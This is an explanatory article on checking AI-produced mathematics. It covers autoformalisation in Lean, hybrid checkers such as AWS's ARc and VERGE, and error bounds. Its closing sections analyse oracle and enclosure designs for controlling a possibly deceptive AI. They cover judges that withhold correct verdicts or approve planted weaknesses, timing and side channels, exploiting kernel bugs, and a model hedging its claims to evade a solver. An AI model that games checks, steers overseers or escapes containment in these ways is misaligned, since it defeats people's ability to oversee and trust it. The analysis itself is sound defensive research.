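The theorem is also about the worst case, so it does not predict how often a translator will fail on ordinary papers. People regularly prove that particular programs stop, even though no algorithm can do this for every program. Similarly, a mathematician who writes "the smallest n such that" normally has a reason to believe such an n exists. The mismatch between four and five derivatives did not come from an undecidable question either, because a reader can find it by comparing the two bounds.

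The example does point to a practical danger, though. Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. Bastounis and colleagues take the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, which equals 0 for every n when x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so nₑ does not exist. A translation that uses this function sets nₑ to 0 and rₑ to 1 without warning, and Lean proves the claim in one step. Mathlib's inverse for non-invertible matrices, in the table above, works the same way. A reader who doesn't know these conventions could easily miss the change in meaning.

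### Ways to check the statement

The most direct remedy is for someone who knows the subject to read the formal statement. The training need not take long. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Mitchell Taylor (2026) estimates that ten hours of classes were enough for him to check confidently that an AI had formalised his papers correctly, and he describes himself as probably the worst student in the class. But he was checking his own theorems. Checking the 5,600 lines of definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups would take much more work.

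Readers also disagree. In Zhang and colleagues' random sample, each pair of the three reviewers agreed on between 76% and 91% of translations. A later check in Lean confirmed two errors that most of the reviewers had missed, both in translations that the AI judges had rejected. One error was a missing condition, a ≤ b, without which the statement was false.

Better presentation may help readers compare the formal statement with the original. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* shows the original and Lean statements side by side and lets readers click through to the definitions, with a warning that people still need to verify faithfulness. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) breaks the comparison into phrases. Its test set has 460 items with 4,982 links between phrases in the text and their formal counterparts. A reader who has to label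 every link is less likely to skip a condition.

A test lemma is a simple fact that should be provable if the definitions are right. To test a definition of "even", one can prove that 4 is even and 3 is not. For a theorem, one can look for an example that meets all its conditions, then try extreme cases such as zero or the empty set. Trying zero shows that Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false.

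A simple test would also have caught one of Claude Opus 5.5's errors. When counting the groups with n elements, the model compared them all using the same built-in multiplication, so the formal count was always 1, even though there are two groups with four elements. Tests like this take little work, and Lean can check them, but they catch only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to test for.

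An AI can translate the Lean version back into ordinary language to compare with the original. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) tested this kind of round-trip check on traffic and wildlife rules. One of the researchers then read 25 of the formal versions. Of the 14 that had passed the check, 1 was not fully faithful, compared with 3 of the 11 that had failed it. The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few rules it could easily be due to chance.

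Bastounis and colleagues object that the translation back must also be faithful, which raises the same problem as the original translation. An AI might recognise Buzzard's formula as an attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem and write out the correct theorem without mentioning zero. Translations of whole proofs normally lose some content. *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps* (2025) reports that its translations captured 86% of the key points.

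**Equivalence checks.** Lean can check a proof that two formal versions of a theorem imply each other. Zhang and colleagues compared 40 translations that an expert had confirmed with other accepted translations of the same statements. They proved equivalence for 113 of 183 pairs, including 67 pairs with different wording. They found no proof for the other 70 in the time allowed, which does not show that the versions differ.

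An equivalence check can accept a wrong translation when the original and the translation are both true. Bastounis and colleagues imagine an AI that translates "there are infinitely many odd numbers" as "there are infinitely many prime numbers". Lean can prove each statement without using the other, which is enough to make them logically equivalent. Zhang and colleagues therefore limited the proof search and required the proof of each statement to use the other.

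The check also needs a trustworthy version to compare with. If two translations of Fermat's Last Theorem both allowed zero, they would be equivalent but both wrong.

### Ways to check the argument

To check whether a written proof is correct, an AI has to translate the proof's steps as well as its conclusion into formal language. *ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that first draws a graph of which steps depend on which. It then turns each step into a separate lemma that can use only the earlier steps the author relied on. Without this restriction, automated provers often take shortcuts. In one case, a prover reused the first step of an argument to prove the third, leaving the second unused.

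If the system cannot prove a step, it tries to prove that the step is false. In the polynomial example, the claimed factorisation would become a separate lemma. Lean could refute it with x = 0, where the two sides are 1 and −1, and the person would learn which step was wrong.

Cabral and colleagues tested the system on 184 undergraduate problems. They used a score from 0 to 1, which is the average share of steps that compile and use the right earlier steps, weighted by how faithful an AI judge considers each step. The system scored 0.545, compared with 0.123 for translating the whole proof at once and 0.072 for translating it step by step without the graph. The comparison favours the system, which automatically gets full credit for using the right earlier steps, and its score is still far below 1.

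In *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard and applied it to the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*. One of Euclid's theorems is that if two angles of a triangle are equal, the sides opposite them are equal. He supposes that one side is longer, cuts off a piece of it equal to the shorter one, and shows that a smaller triangle would then equal a larger one. A much shorter Lean proof compares the triangle with its mirror image. It is valid, but it doesn't show whether Euclid's argument works.

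Mao and colleagues require a faithful formal proof to meet five conditions:

1. The pieces into which they divide the written proof include all of it, in order.
2. Each piece makes one claim.
3. The formal version of each claim and assumption is faithful.
4. The formal claims come in the same order as the written ones.
5. Any earlier theorem that a piece cites appears in the formal proof before that piece's claim.

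A script can check the first, fourth and fifth conditions, but human experts must check the other two. They still have to read, but the method divides the work into small comparisons, each easier than judging a whole proof.

The method found at least 52 gaps in the 92 proofs, including two places where the translated text cites the wrong proposition. Euclid's theorems are not in doubt, so an ordinary formalisation would have repaired these gaps without recording them.

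The researchers argue that a formal version can never be completely faithful to a written proof, because Lean will accept the formal version only if it supplies whatever the original leaves out. The method can record each addition, so that a reader can decide whether the author left out something obvious or something essential.

### When the truth of the theorem is enough

Many users only need to know that a result is true, even if the written argument for it is wrong. An engineer who wants to replace one circuit with another needs to know that the two are equivalent, and any valid proof will do. Mathematicians often have similar needs. Taylor uses autoformalisation to check quickly whether a theorem is correct. A long paper on differential equations may have five or six largely separate parts, and a formal proof of one part lets him take more risks with the others.

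In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) find the written proof of the Navier–Stokes result mostly incomprehensible, but they have little doubt that the solution is correct because of the Lean proof. Without the Lean proof, mathematicians might have spent months deciding whether to believe the paper. Bastounis and colleagues accept that knowing a theorem is true can be useful, even though they would not trust the written proof without ordinary peer review.

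A formal check is a good answer to objections about a proof's argument, provided that the formal theorem matches the original. It does not help if, for example, the formal theorem allows zero but the original excludes it.

Other users do need the argument. A teacher marks the student's reasoning, and a referee recommends the paper the author wrote. A mathematician may want to reuse a lemma from the middle of a proof or apply the proof's method to another problem. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, go further and object to treating mathematics as a supply of checked results.

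The argument matters most when nobody doubts the theorem. Mathematicians had accepted Fermat's Last Theorem for decades before Anthropic formalised it, so Avigad and colleagues think the value of such a formalisation depends on what people can do with it beyond confirming the result. They expect Anthropic's 13 million lines to have little lasting use. Buzzard is continuing his own formalisation of a more modern proof.

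## Combining AI judgment with a formal checker

A *hybrid* is a procedure whose verdict depends on both a learned model and a formal checker. The meaning of its acceptance depends on the AI's job. An AI that only looks for proofs can waste time, but it cannot make a sound kernel accept a false statement. If the AI also translates the statement or judges some of the steps, its mistakes can lead to a false acceptance.

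The table gives the sentence that a reader may assert after an acceptance, assuming that the formal checker works.

| What the AI does | What an acceptance supports |
|---|---|
| Searches for a proof of a statement that people wrote | "This formal statement, which people wrote, follows from these axioms." |
| Translates the statement and searches for a proof | "The formal statement that an AI made from this text follows from these axioms." |
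| Judges the steps that the formal checker does not cover | "The formal versions of these steps follow from these assumptions, and a model judged the other steps correct." |
| Weighs a formal result together with other evidence | "A model or scoring formula rated the work correct, partly because a formal checker accepted this part of it." |
| Answers a question and proves the answer to a verifier | "This answer passed a verifier that accepts any given wrong answer with probability at most s." |

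### Searching for a proof

Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh (2026), in *ProofSketcher*, describe a system that starts from a theorem already written in formal logic:

1. A language model writes a sketch of the proof. Each step has a goal and a method, such as induction or splitting into cases, and may leave gaps to fill later.
2. A small kernel expands each step into formal claims that need proofs. If a step splits into cases by whether n is even, the kernel asks for one proof that assumes n is even and another that assumes it is not.
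3. The kernel proves each claim with its own rules or sends it to an outside solver. The solver must return a certificate, which a separate program checks.
4. If a claim fails, the kernel reports the step and the cause, such as a missing lemma or an unmet condition. The model then rewrites only that step.
5. The system accepts the theorem once every claim has a proof, and gives up after a fixed number of repairs.

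The kernel works out what remains to be proved, so a model that forgets a case cannot get the theorem accepted without it.

The system proved 92.2% of the olympiad-level problems in miniF2F, compared with 88.9% for an earlier prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2. On ProofNet, which pairs theorems in ordinary language with Lean versions, it proved 44.6%, compared with 37.1% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The paper does not name the system's language model, so a stronger model might account for the improvement. The paper also describes a kernel for a simpler logic than Lean's, but does not explain how the Lean problems in these tests were passed to it.

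Kommuru and colleagues first list the trusted base as the kernel, the certificate checker and the store of finished proofs. Later they add the code that translates claims for the outside solvers, and warn that such code is a common source of subtle errors. If this code dropped a condition, the solver could return a valid certificate for the wrong claim. But the translator is an ordinary program with fixed rules, so people can read and test it.

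### A mathematician's own papers

When an AI also translates the theorem, someone has to confirm that the formal statement is the right one. Taylor describes doing this for his own research after a short course on Lean. In February 2026 Jaume de Dios Pont, the colleague who had taught the course, suggested that language models could now formalise whole papers. Within a month, they had formalised two of their joint papers in Lean. The code was very poor and the process was difficult, but both have improved greatly since. By November, more than a dozen people in their research community had verified papers this way. One of them, Lukas Liehr, had no experience with Lean before March and has since produced several million lines of Lean code.

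Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor provide prompts in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* for papers under 150 pages that need no background beyond Mathlib. For a one-off proof, they care little about code quality, since the code only has to compile. The author must make sure that the Lean theorem is the intended one.

To practise, the group played a game in which a model produced two Lean versions of a theorem, one from Mathlib and one with a subtle error, and the players had to work out which was wrong and why. One theorem in the guide states that √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2 if a and b are both at least 0. Requiring only that ab is at least 0 would be a subtle error, because a = b = −1 would then give 1 ≤ −1, which is false.

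An author who reads the translated statement carefully can claim more than the table's sentence for such statements, because the author knows what the theorem should say and has compared the two versions. Other readers then rely on that comparison. These accounts also come from enthusiasts, so they show that the method can work for research papers but not how often it does.

UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026) describes a similar project in computer arithmetic. The researcher reviewed the AI agent's to-do list and told it to go step by step. The agent began by copying the paper's definitions of number formats into Lean and writing a definition of rounding. For proofs, it tended to write a whole attempt, read Lean's error messages and fix the failures. This is harmless for proofs, because the kernel checks the final version, but it would be a poor way to decide what a definition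 should mean.

### Translating policies into logic

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a hybrid called Automated Reasoning checks, or ARc, which compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, most of them AWS employees, explain how it works:

1. A language model turns the policy into variables and logical rules, which the company's experts can inspect, test and correct.
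2. When the chatbot answers a question, several models separately translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion.
3. An SMT solver compares the translations. With the default setting, three models must agree on the meaning.
4. The solver checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the policy.

Their example is a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Visitors over 65 get a 40% discount but pay a $10 processing fee. They can cover up to half of the price with credit, which costs 60 cents per dollar, but then their discount is at most 25%. A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

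A senior with $35.40 asks to visit in the low season, and the chatbot replies that the money is not enough. The visit costs $35.75 without credit, but buying $15 of credit for $9 brings the total down to about $35.34, which the senior can afford. The solver found a combination of this kind, so ARc did not accept the chatbot's answer. Two older Claude models that were asked to judge the answer themselves marked it valid.

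The researchers also tested ARc on 1,689 answers with known verdicts. It accepted 169 of the 1,131 correct answers and 10 of the 558 incorrect ones. They report 99.4% soundness, which they define as one minus the share of all answers that the system wrongly accepts, so a system that accepted nothing would score 100%. Of the answers ARc accepted, 5.6% were wrong. Most of these errors probably arose in translation, since the logic is unlikely to be at fault.

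A learned judge on its own did nearly as well on that measure. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the same answers with extended thinking, 7.3% of its acceptances were wrong. ARc accepted far fewer of the incorrect answers than the judge did (1.8% against 8.8%), but also far fewer of the correct ones (15% against 55%), so acceptance by ARc was only slightly stronger evidence that an answer was correct. ARc's advantage is that a person can check the rules it used and, when an answer does not follow, the case it gives in which the answer fails.

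### Dividing the steps between a solver and a judge

*VeriCoT* describes a formal checker for a model's written reasoning. The checker translates each step into first-order logic, which has symbols for "and", "not", "for every" and "there exists", and looks for steps that are incorrect or lack support. Answers whose reasoning passed were right more often than the model's answers overall. When the researchers gave the model this feedback and let it revise, the share of its reasoning that passed rose by 46% in relative terms, which would turn a pass rate of 50% into 73%. The share of answers that were both right and verified rose by 41%, so the feedback also improved the answers, though some of the rise in the pass rate could come from the model learning to write in a way that suits the checker.

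Some steps are hard to put into logic at all. Singh, Cassel and colleagues (2026), in *VERGE*, therefore use a solver for some claims and AI judges for others:

1. A model writes an answer and divides it into single claims.
2. The model sorts the claims by type. Mathematical, logical and temporal claims go to the solver, while common-sense, vague and probabilistic ones go to the judges.
3. For each claim that goes to the solver, the model writes three formal versions. The system continues only if at least two are logically equivalent.
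4. The solver determines whether the claim follows from the given facts, contradicts them, or is merely possible.
5. A formula combines the results into one score for the whole answer.

A claim scores 1.0 if the solver proves it, 0.9 if the judges support it, 0.7 if it is merely possible, and 0 if it contradicts the facts. The score for the answer is

m × max(0.5, 1 − d/(m + 0.01))

where m is the average of the claims' scores and d is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. The system accepts an answer that scores at least 0.75 if its claims are also consistent with one another.

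An answer can therefore pass with no proved claims. If the judges support every claim, the average is 0.9, the standard deviation is 0, and the answer scores 0.9. An answer with four proved claims and one that is only possible scores about 0.82 and also passes, although the facts do not imply the fifth claim.

The wording of a claim can also determine whether the solver or the judges check it. The model labels claims that contain words such as "likely" or "possibly" as vague, so "the total is 12" would go to the solver and "the total is likely 12" would go to the judges. A model that learned to hedge its claims could avoid the solver altogether.

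With GPT-OSS-120B, VERGE raised the share of right answers from 32.0% to 84.7% on FOLIO, a set of logic problems, and from 38.4% to 58.9% on BBEH, a set of harder reasoning problems. These figures do not measure how often an accepted answer is wrong, which a user needs to know to rely on the verdict.

VERGE's formula gives formal results a fixed weight, but a learned judge that weighs them with other evidence is harder to predict. Suppose an AI referee reviews OpenAI's paper on Lech's conjecture and sees that Lean accepted Corollary 5.4. The referee may reasonably treat this as some evidence that the authors were careful. But if it then accepts the main theorem, that verdict is still a learned judgment, and measuring its error rate requires tests in which the judge also sees formal results of this kind.

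### Models that prove their own answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a model to convince a verifier that people have written and analysed. The model receives a question and gives an answer. The verifier may then ask it further questions, and finally accepts or rejects the answer. The verifier needs two properties:

- **Completeness:** there is an honest prover that can always get the correct answer accepted.
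- **Soundness:** if the answer is wrong, no prover can get it accepted with a probability above s, a small number called the soundness error.

The soundness guarantee covers every question and every prover, even one that has unlimited computing power and knows the verifier's code.

The guarantee about the model is weaker because it is an average. A model is β-self-proving if the verifier accepts its answers with probability at least β on questions drawn from a stated distribution. A fraction of at least β − s of its answers are then correct. For example, if the verifier accepts 96% of the answers and s is 1%, accepted wrong answers make up at most 1% of all answers, so at least 95% are correct.

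The experiment used greatest common divisors. For example, the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42 is 6, and a proof consists of the numbers 3 and −2. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 30 and 42, and that 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide the left side of this equation, and therefore 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6. This verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so s is 0.

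Amit and colleagues trained small models on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| Imitating accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Imitating accepted proofs, then rewards for new ones | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Imitating accepted proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

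Training a model against this verifier is safer than training it against a learned judge, because the verifier doesn't accept wrong answers that the model could exploit. The remaining risks are a bug in the verifier's code and a mistaken definition of the right answer.

The method needs a precise definition of a correct answer and a verifier that does less work than it would take to solve the problem. Both exist for common divisors and for formal theorems. Amit and colleagues count models that write Lean proofs as examples of their idea. Nobody has such a verifier for checking whether a prose argument is convincing. Their training methods also require a separate model for each task.

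*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers the case where the verifier is a person. People can make mistakes when carrying out a check, so a procedure that is sound in theory may be unsound in practice.

### How the errors add up

Suppose an AI translates a theorem into Lean, the kernel checks most of the proof, and a learned judge checks the two remaining steps. For each part, the list gives the largest chance that a submission contains an error which that part lets through. The numbers are illustrative, not measured:

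- Kernel: 0.0001
- Translation: 0.05
- First judged step: 0.03
- Second judged step: 0.03

The hybrid can accept a false theorem only if at least one of these errors occurs, so the chance of a false acceptance is at most the sum of their probabilities, 0.1101, or about 11%. This rule, the union bound, holds even if the errors are related. If they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is slightly lower, about 10.6%.

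Improving the kernel makes almost no difference:

| Change to the hybrid | Bound on false acceptance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1101 |
| Perfect kernel | 0.1100 |
| Half as many translation errors | 0.0851 |
| Kernel checks the two judged steps, with no added translation errors | 0.0501 |
| Ten judged steps instead of two | 0.3501 |

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, similarly concludes that for software agents, the specification limits the reliability of the whole procedure more than the power of the verification algorithm does. Models wrote formal specifications with valid syntax more than 90% of the time, but the meaning was often wrong.

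The true risk can be below the bound, because a theorem may be true even if its translation is unfaithful. But the illustrative figures could also be too optimistic. Translation error rates are around 1% for the newest models on textbook statements, but far higher on advanced material. When checking difficult proofs, even good judges have accepted over a quarter of the invalid ones.

The bound on false acceptances is also a share of all submissions, not just the accepted ones. If the hybrid accepts only one submission in five, false acceptances could be 11% of all submissions and 55% of the accepted ones. Similarly, the 10 false acceptances in ARc's test were 0.6% of all answers but 5.6% of the accepted ones.

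Finally, soundness holds for every possible proof, but the error rates for translation and judging are averages over some stream of work, so a bound that adds the two kinds of figure also holds only on average. If a model makes many attempts and submits whatever passes, someone has to measure the translation and judging errors again.

### A third verdict

A hybrid checker may find no proof because the library lacks a definition, the prover is too weak, the translation is wrong, or the work contains an error. If it can answer only "accept" or "reject", it rejects in all four cases, and readers may conclude that the work is wrong.

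Three verdicts avoid this:

- **Established:** the formal checker accepted a proof of the claim.
- **Refuted:** the formal checker accepted a proof that the claim is false, or verified a counterexample.
- **Not established:** the procedure found neither.

In the experiment on common divisors, most of the answers the model failed to prove were correct. The model that imitated accepted proofs without intermediate steps failed to prove 39.7% of its answers, and about 97% of those unproved answers were correct. With intermediate steps, it failed to prove 4%, and about two-thirds of those were correct.

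A missing library is a temporary obstacle. David Muñoz-Lahoz maintains a Lean library for Banach lattices, the branch of analysis he and Taylor work in. He began building it when he heard that AI could write Lean code, and the core theory was in place within two months. A paper in this field could therefore have gone from "not established" to "established" in early 2026 with no change to its mathematics.

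ARc makes finer distinctions, with seven possible results. It calls an answer valid if the policy implies it, invalid if the policy contradicts it, and satisfiable if the policy allows it but does not imply it. "Impossible" means that the premises contradict the policy. The other three results give no information about whether the answer is right. ARc returns them when the text was too complex, the translations disagreed, or the models could not express the text in the policy's variables.

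On ARc's benchmark, the lack of a "valid" verdict was almost no evidence that an answer was incorrect. About 33% of all answers were incorrect, compared with 36% of those ARc did not accept. Treating every answer without that verdict as incorrect would have been wrong nearly two times out of three.

If a formal version has a syntax error or the solver runs out of time, VERGE sends the claim to the judges, who may support it and give it a score of 0.9. This keeps the system from getting stuck, but it also means that VERGE can treat a claim that was not formally established as almost established. A safer design would leave the formal result unchanged and report the judges' opinion beside it.

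A refutation also needs care, because it applies to the formal version of a claim. Lean can refute a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zero, but the theorem itself is true. Before telling an author that a claim is false, someone should check whether the counterexample contradicts the claim as originally written. This is usually quick because the counterexample is specific.

### Cost and coverage

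Formal checking takes a lot of work to start, because someone has to define the subject's concepts before anyone can check a theorem about them. Later checks take less work. A company that uses ARc translates its policy once and then applies the translation to every question, and authors in Taylor's field can all use the same library. Learned judges need no such preparation, and the cheapest cost a fraction of a cent per proof.

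Large formal proofs are also slow to recheck, as Buzzard's account for the Xena Project shows. For some claims in ProofSketcher, checking the solver's certificate can take longer than any other step.

Avigad and colleagues support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics, but they fear that rushing to formalise everything would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage.

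A formal checker may cover only part of a text. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy accepts late homework with a doctor's note but has no variable for whether the note is genuine, ARc may classify the statement as valid. According to the documentation, each source document is also limited to 50,000 characters, and exponents and irrational numbers may make a check fail. Customers pay for every check, whatever the result.

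Judges can fill some of these gaps. Naik and colleagues study judges partly because current autoformalisation methods still struggle with the variety and ambiguity of written proofs. It makes sense to use the formal checker where the statement is easy to translate and a mistake would be serious, to use a judge for the rest, and to record which parts each one checked.

### What a verdict should report

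Readers who see a label such as "formally verified" may not realize that part of a hybrid checker is learned. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses and "provable assurance" in detecting false ones. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the 99% figure and promises validation with "mathematical rigor". The rigour applies to the solver's inference from the translated premises to the translated conclusion. Language models do the translation, and AWS states in its documentation that the accuracy of the result depends on it.

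The advertised 99% accuracy figure is also easy to misread. Accuracy normally means the share of all verdicts that are right, and by that definition ARc scored 42.4% on the benchmark described above, because it did not accept most of the correct answers. The 99% may come from a different test or definition, but a customer would need to know which.

Google DeepMind uses a better label for its collection of AI-formalised papers, stating that Lean's kernel has checked the proofs and that they contain no `sorry`. It adds that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the papers and whether the major theorems the papers cite are stated correctly in Lean.

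A single score has the same weakness as a vague label. VERGE's 0.9 is not a 90% chance that an answer is right, and it doesn't show whether the solver proved anything. A verdict should instead list what each part of the hybrid did. For an imaginary paper, it might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Theorem 1 in the second version of the paper, with its formal statement |
| Translation | An AI wrote the statement and its definitions, and the paper's author read both |
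| Formal check | Lean's kernel and Nanoda accepted a proof of Theorem 1 that assumes Lemmas 3 and 4, using only the three standard axioms |
| Judged steps | A named model accepted the written proofs of Lemmas 3 and 4 |
| Judge's record | It accepted 15 of 500 wrong proofs of similar lemmas |
| Attempts | The judge accepted the third version of Lemma 4 after rejecting two |
| Not checked | The written proof of Theorem 1 and the numerical examples |
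| Verdict | Established if Lemmas 3 and 4 are true |

A Lean theorem can include lemmas that an AI judge has checked as explicit assumptions. The kernel then checks that the theorem's conclusion follows from them, and anyone who reads the formal statement can see which lemmas the judge had to check. If someone later proves one of those lemmas in Lean, they can remove that assumption and leave the rest of the proof as it is.

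## One-bit answers from an AI that may mislead

An AI that checks or writes proofs usually also writes to the people who use it. If it has aims of its own, it could use that text to talk them into something harmful. People can reduce this danger by writing the proposed solutions themselves and letting the AI answer only "yes" or "no" to each.

### Restricting an oracle

In AI safety research, an *oracle* is an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways to control an oracle and found considerable challenges even with this narrow approach. An answer alone can do harm because people act on it.

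*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that an oracle is extremely intelligent, wants to escape, and could write at least one message that would lead people to release it. If the oracle can write anything, it will choose that message. The paper therefore proposes a low-bandwidth oracle, which must pick its answer from a list that people believe is harmless. In the extreme case, it is asked a single question and can answer only "yes" or "no", neither of which is likely to get it released.

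Answers that are harmless one at a time may be dangerous together. Suppose people trust any message of up to 5 bits (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer), but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs a 10-bit reply. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the reply and another for the second. If nobody can check the first half before the second arrives, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want people to check each answer and settle its reward before asking the next question. Each oracle must also pursue only its reward for the current question, or it might build up a message over many answers.

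Some questions are bad to ask an oracle because the answer changes the outcome. If an oracle predicts that a share price will rise, investors may buy the share and make the prediction come true. Proofs avoid this problem because the oracle's answer doesn't affect whether a theorem is true.

A short list of possible answers also makes it hard to get advice on open-ended questions. Armstrong's *Contest* of 2019 offered $1,000 for questions that would be safe and useful. His own example was choosing among a million research projects. The oracle names one, people fund it along with another picked at random, and the oracle gets its reward if its choice has done better after a year. One of the winners listed in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* is an idea for criticising plans. People write down possible lines of criticism and the oracle picks one for them to pursue, so they still have to find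 the flaw themselves.

### When a learned judge chooses the bit

Suppose engineers propose ten repairs for a security flaw, and three of them work. An AI judge whose goal is to preserve the flaw can reject those three and approve one that fails. It can do this without writing anything persuasive, because the engineers have already decided to install whatever it approves.

The restriction limits the judge to choosing among repairs that people wrote. That protection disappears if a copy of the same AI wrote some of them, since the copy could plant a weakness for the judge to recognise and approve. Testing the judge on repairs of known quality would reveal incompetence, but a judge with hidden aims, like a classifier with a backdoor, might perform well on every test.

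Withholding is harder to notice than a false approval. In a scenario from one reply to Armstrong's contest, a hostile AI is about to take over, and one of the options on the oracle's list would stop it. If the hostile AI would give the oracle the highest possible reward, the oracle would recommend a different option.

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes using chess to study advice from an AI that may be deceptive. Each player must decide whether to follow suggestions from a private chess oracle that might be trying to mislead them. The paper describes the oracle approach as only moderately promising and likely to work for a short time at best.

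Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, tries to remove the motive to mislead. With a small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits until the truth is known, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where o is the oracle's answer, F is the true value, and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. S is a score such as −(F − o)², which is highest on average when o is the expected value of F.

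For a proof, F could be 1 if experts find it correct and 0 if they do not. The oracle's best answer is then its honest estimate of the probability that they will find it correct. A program could turn this into one bit by releasing "yes" only when the estimate is above, say, 99%. The oracle would gain nothing by manipulating its readers, because it is rewarded only when no one reads its answer.

In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies, where publishing a prediction changed the profit. The network's error fell to zero for predictions that nobody saw, but not for published ones. Judging proofs should not produce this gap, because publishing a verdict does not change the proof. The method still relies on experts who can recognise a wrong proof, and on an AI that pursues only this reward, which training might not produce.

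### A kernel inside the enclosure

A kernel can prevent false approvals whatever the AI's goals are. Paul Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010) illustrates a version of this with a genie in a bottle. The genie wants to destroy civilisation, but it wants even more to be released into another world rather than destroyed. The bottle's owner can pass the genie's messages through any filter.

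Christiano first considers a filter that lets out only valid solutions, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was then an open problem. He rejects this because a valid proof could also contain a threat or a trick in coded form. His second filter reports only whether the genie found a solution. With a modern proof assistant, the procedure would be:

1. Trusted people write the formal statement and choose the permitted axioms.
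2. The AI has a fixed time, such as ten minutes, to write a proof inside a sealed enclosure.
3. A kernel in the same enclosure checks the proof.
4. When the time is up, and never earlier, the enclosure releases one bit, which is "yes" if the kernel accepted the proof and "no" otherwise.

Answering at a fixed time stops the AI from sending information through the timing of its answer. The proof can be millions of lines long, since nobody outside reads it. A sound kernel will not release a "yes" unless the AI has a valid proof, but an AI that has one can still cause a "no" by withholding it. To counter this, Christiano proposes rewarding the AI after every "yes" and punishing it after every "no".

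Building the enclosure is a separate problem, because even an AI that sends no messages affects its surroundings through its computer's heat and radiation. Christiano's companion post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, suggests fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run an encrypted program without decrypting it. The AI and the checker would both run encrypted, and the key holder would decrypt only the checker's bit. *FHE can't save us* estimates that this multiplies computation by between 1,000 and 1,000,000, so an hour's search for a proof would take between six weeks and 114 years on the same hardware.

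### Counting the answers to ten proposals

Suppose people submit ten proposals, each with a formal statement that it meets its requirements. Three are correct and the AI can prove them. The other seven are wrong.

A learned judge can answer "yes" or "no" to each of the ten proposals, so it can return any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of answers. Only eight of these avoid approving a wrong proposal, because the judge must answer "no" to all seven wrong ones and can answer either way on the other three.

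If the kernel is sound and trusted people have fixed the statements, only those eight patterns are possible. The AI can choose whether to prove each of the three correct proposals, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations, but it cannot change the result for the other seven. Its influence falls from ten bits to three.

The AI can still steer a decision with three bits. If it prefers one of the three correct proposals, it can prove only that one, and people will probably adopt it. In seven of the eight patterns, the AI withholds the proof of at least one correct proposal.

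People can make withholding easier to notice by also asking for a proof of each statement's negation. A wrong proposal can then come back as "refuted" instead of "not established". If a finite calculation could settle the question, as with whether two circuits are equivalent, one of the two proofs must exist. If the AI gives neither, it either could not find the proof in time or chose not to give it.

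If all seven wrong proposals can be refuted, this change lets the AI choose between a verdict and silence on all ten, so there are again 1,024 patterns. None contains a false verdict, but the AI can send ten bits through its choice of which verdicts to withhold. One solution is for the enclosure to release the ten verdicts only if the kernel has settled them all, and otherwise to release a single signal that the set is incomplete. The AI can then choose only whether all ten correct verdicts are released or none are.

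| Arrangement | Possible results | Results that approve a wrong proposal | Results that withhold a correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned judge answers freely | 1,024 | 1,016 | 896 |
| Kernel checks proofs | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Kernel checks proofs and refutations | 1,024 | 0 | 896 |
| The same, released only if all ten are settled | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The last arrangement works best for small groups of similar questions, because one hard proposal can delay the other nine. It also fails if some statement can be neither proved nor refuted from the chosen axioms.

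### Where the filter is weak

The enclosed AI may be the most capable attacker a kernel faces. Only one bit comes out, but the AI can send the kernel unlimited text. A soundness bug would let the AI obtain a false "yes", and a bug that corrupts memory might let it take over the program that releases the bit.

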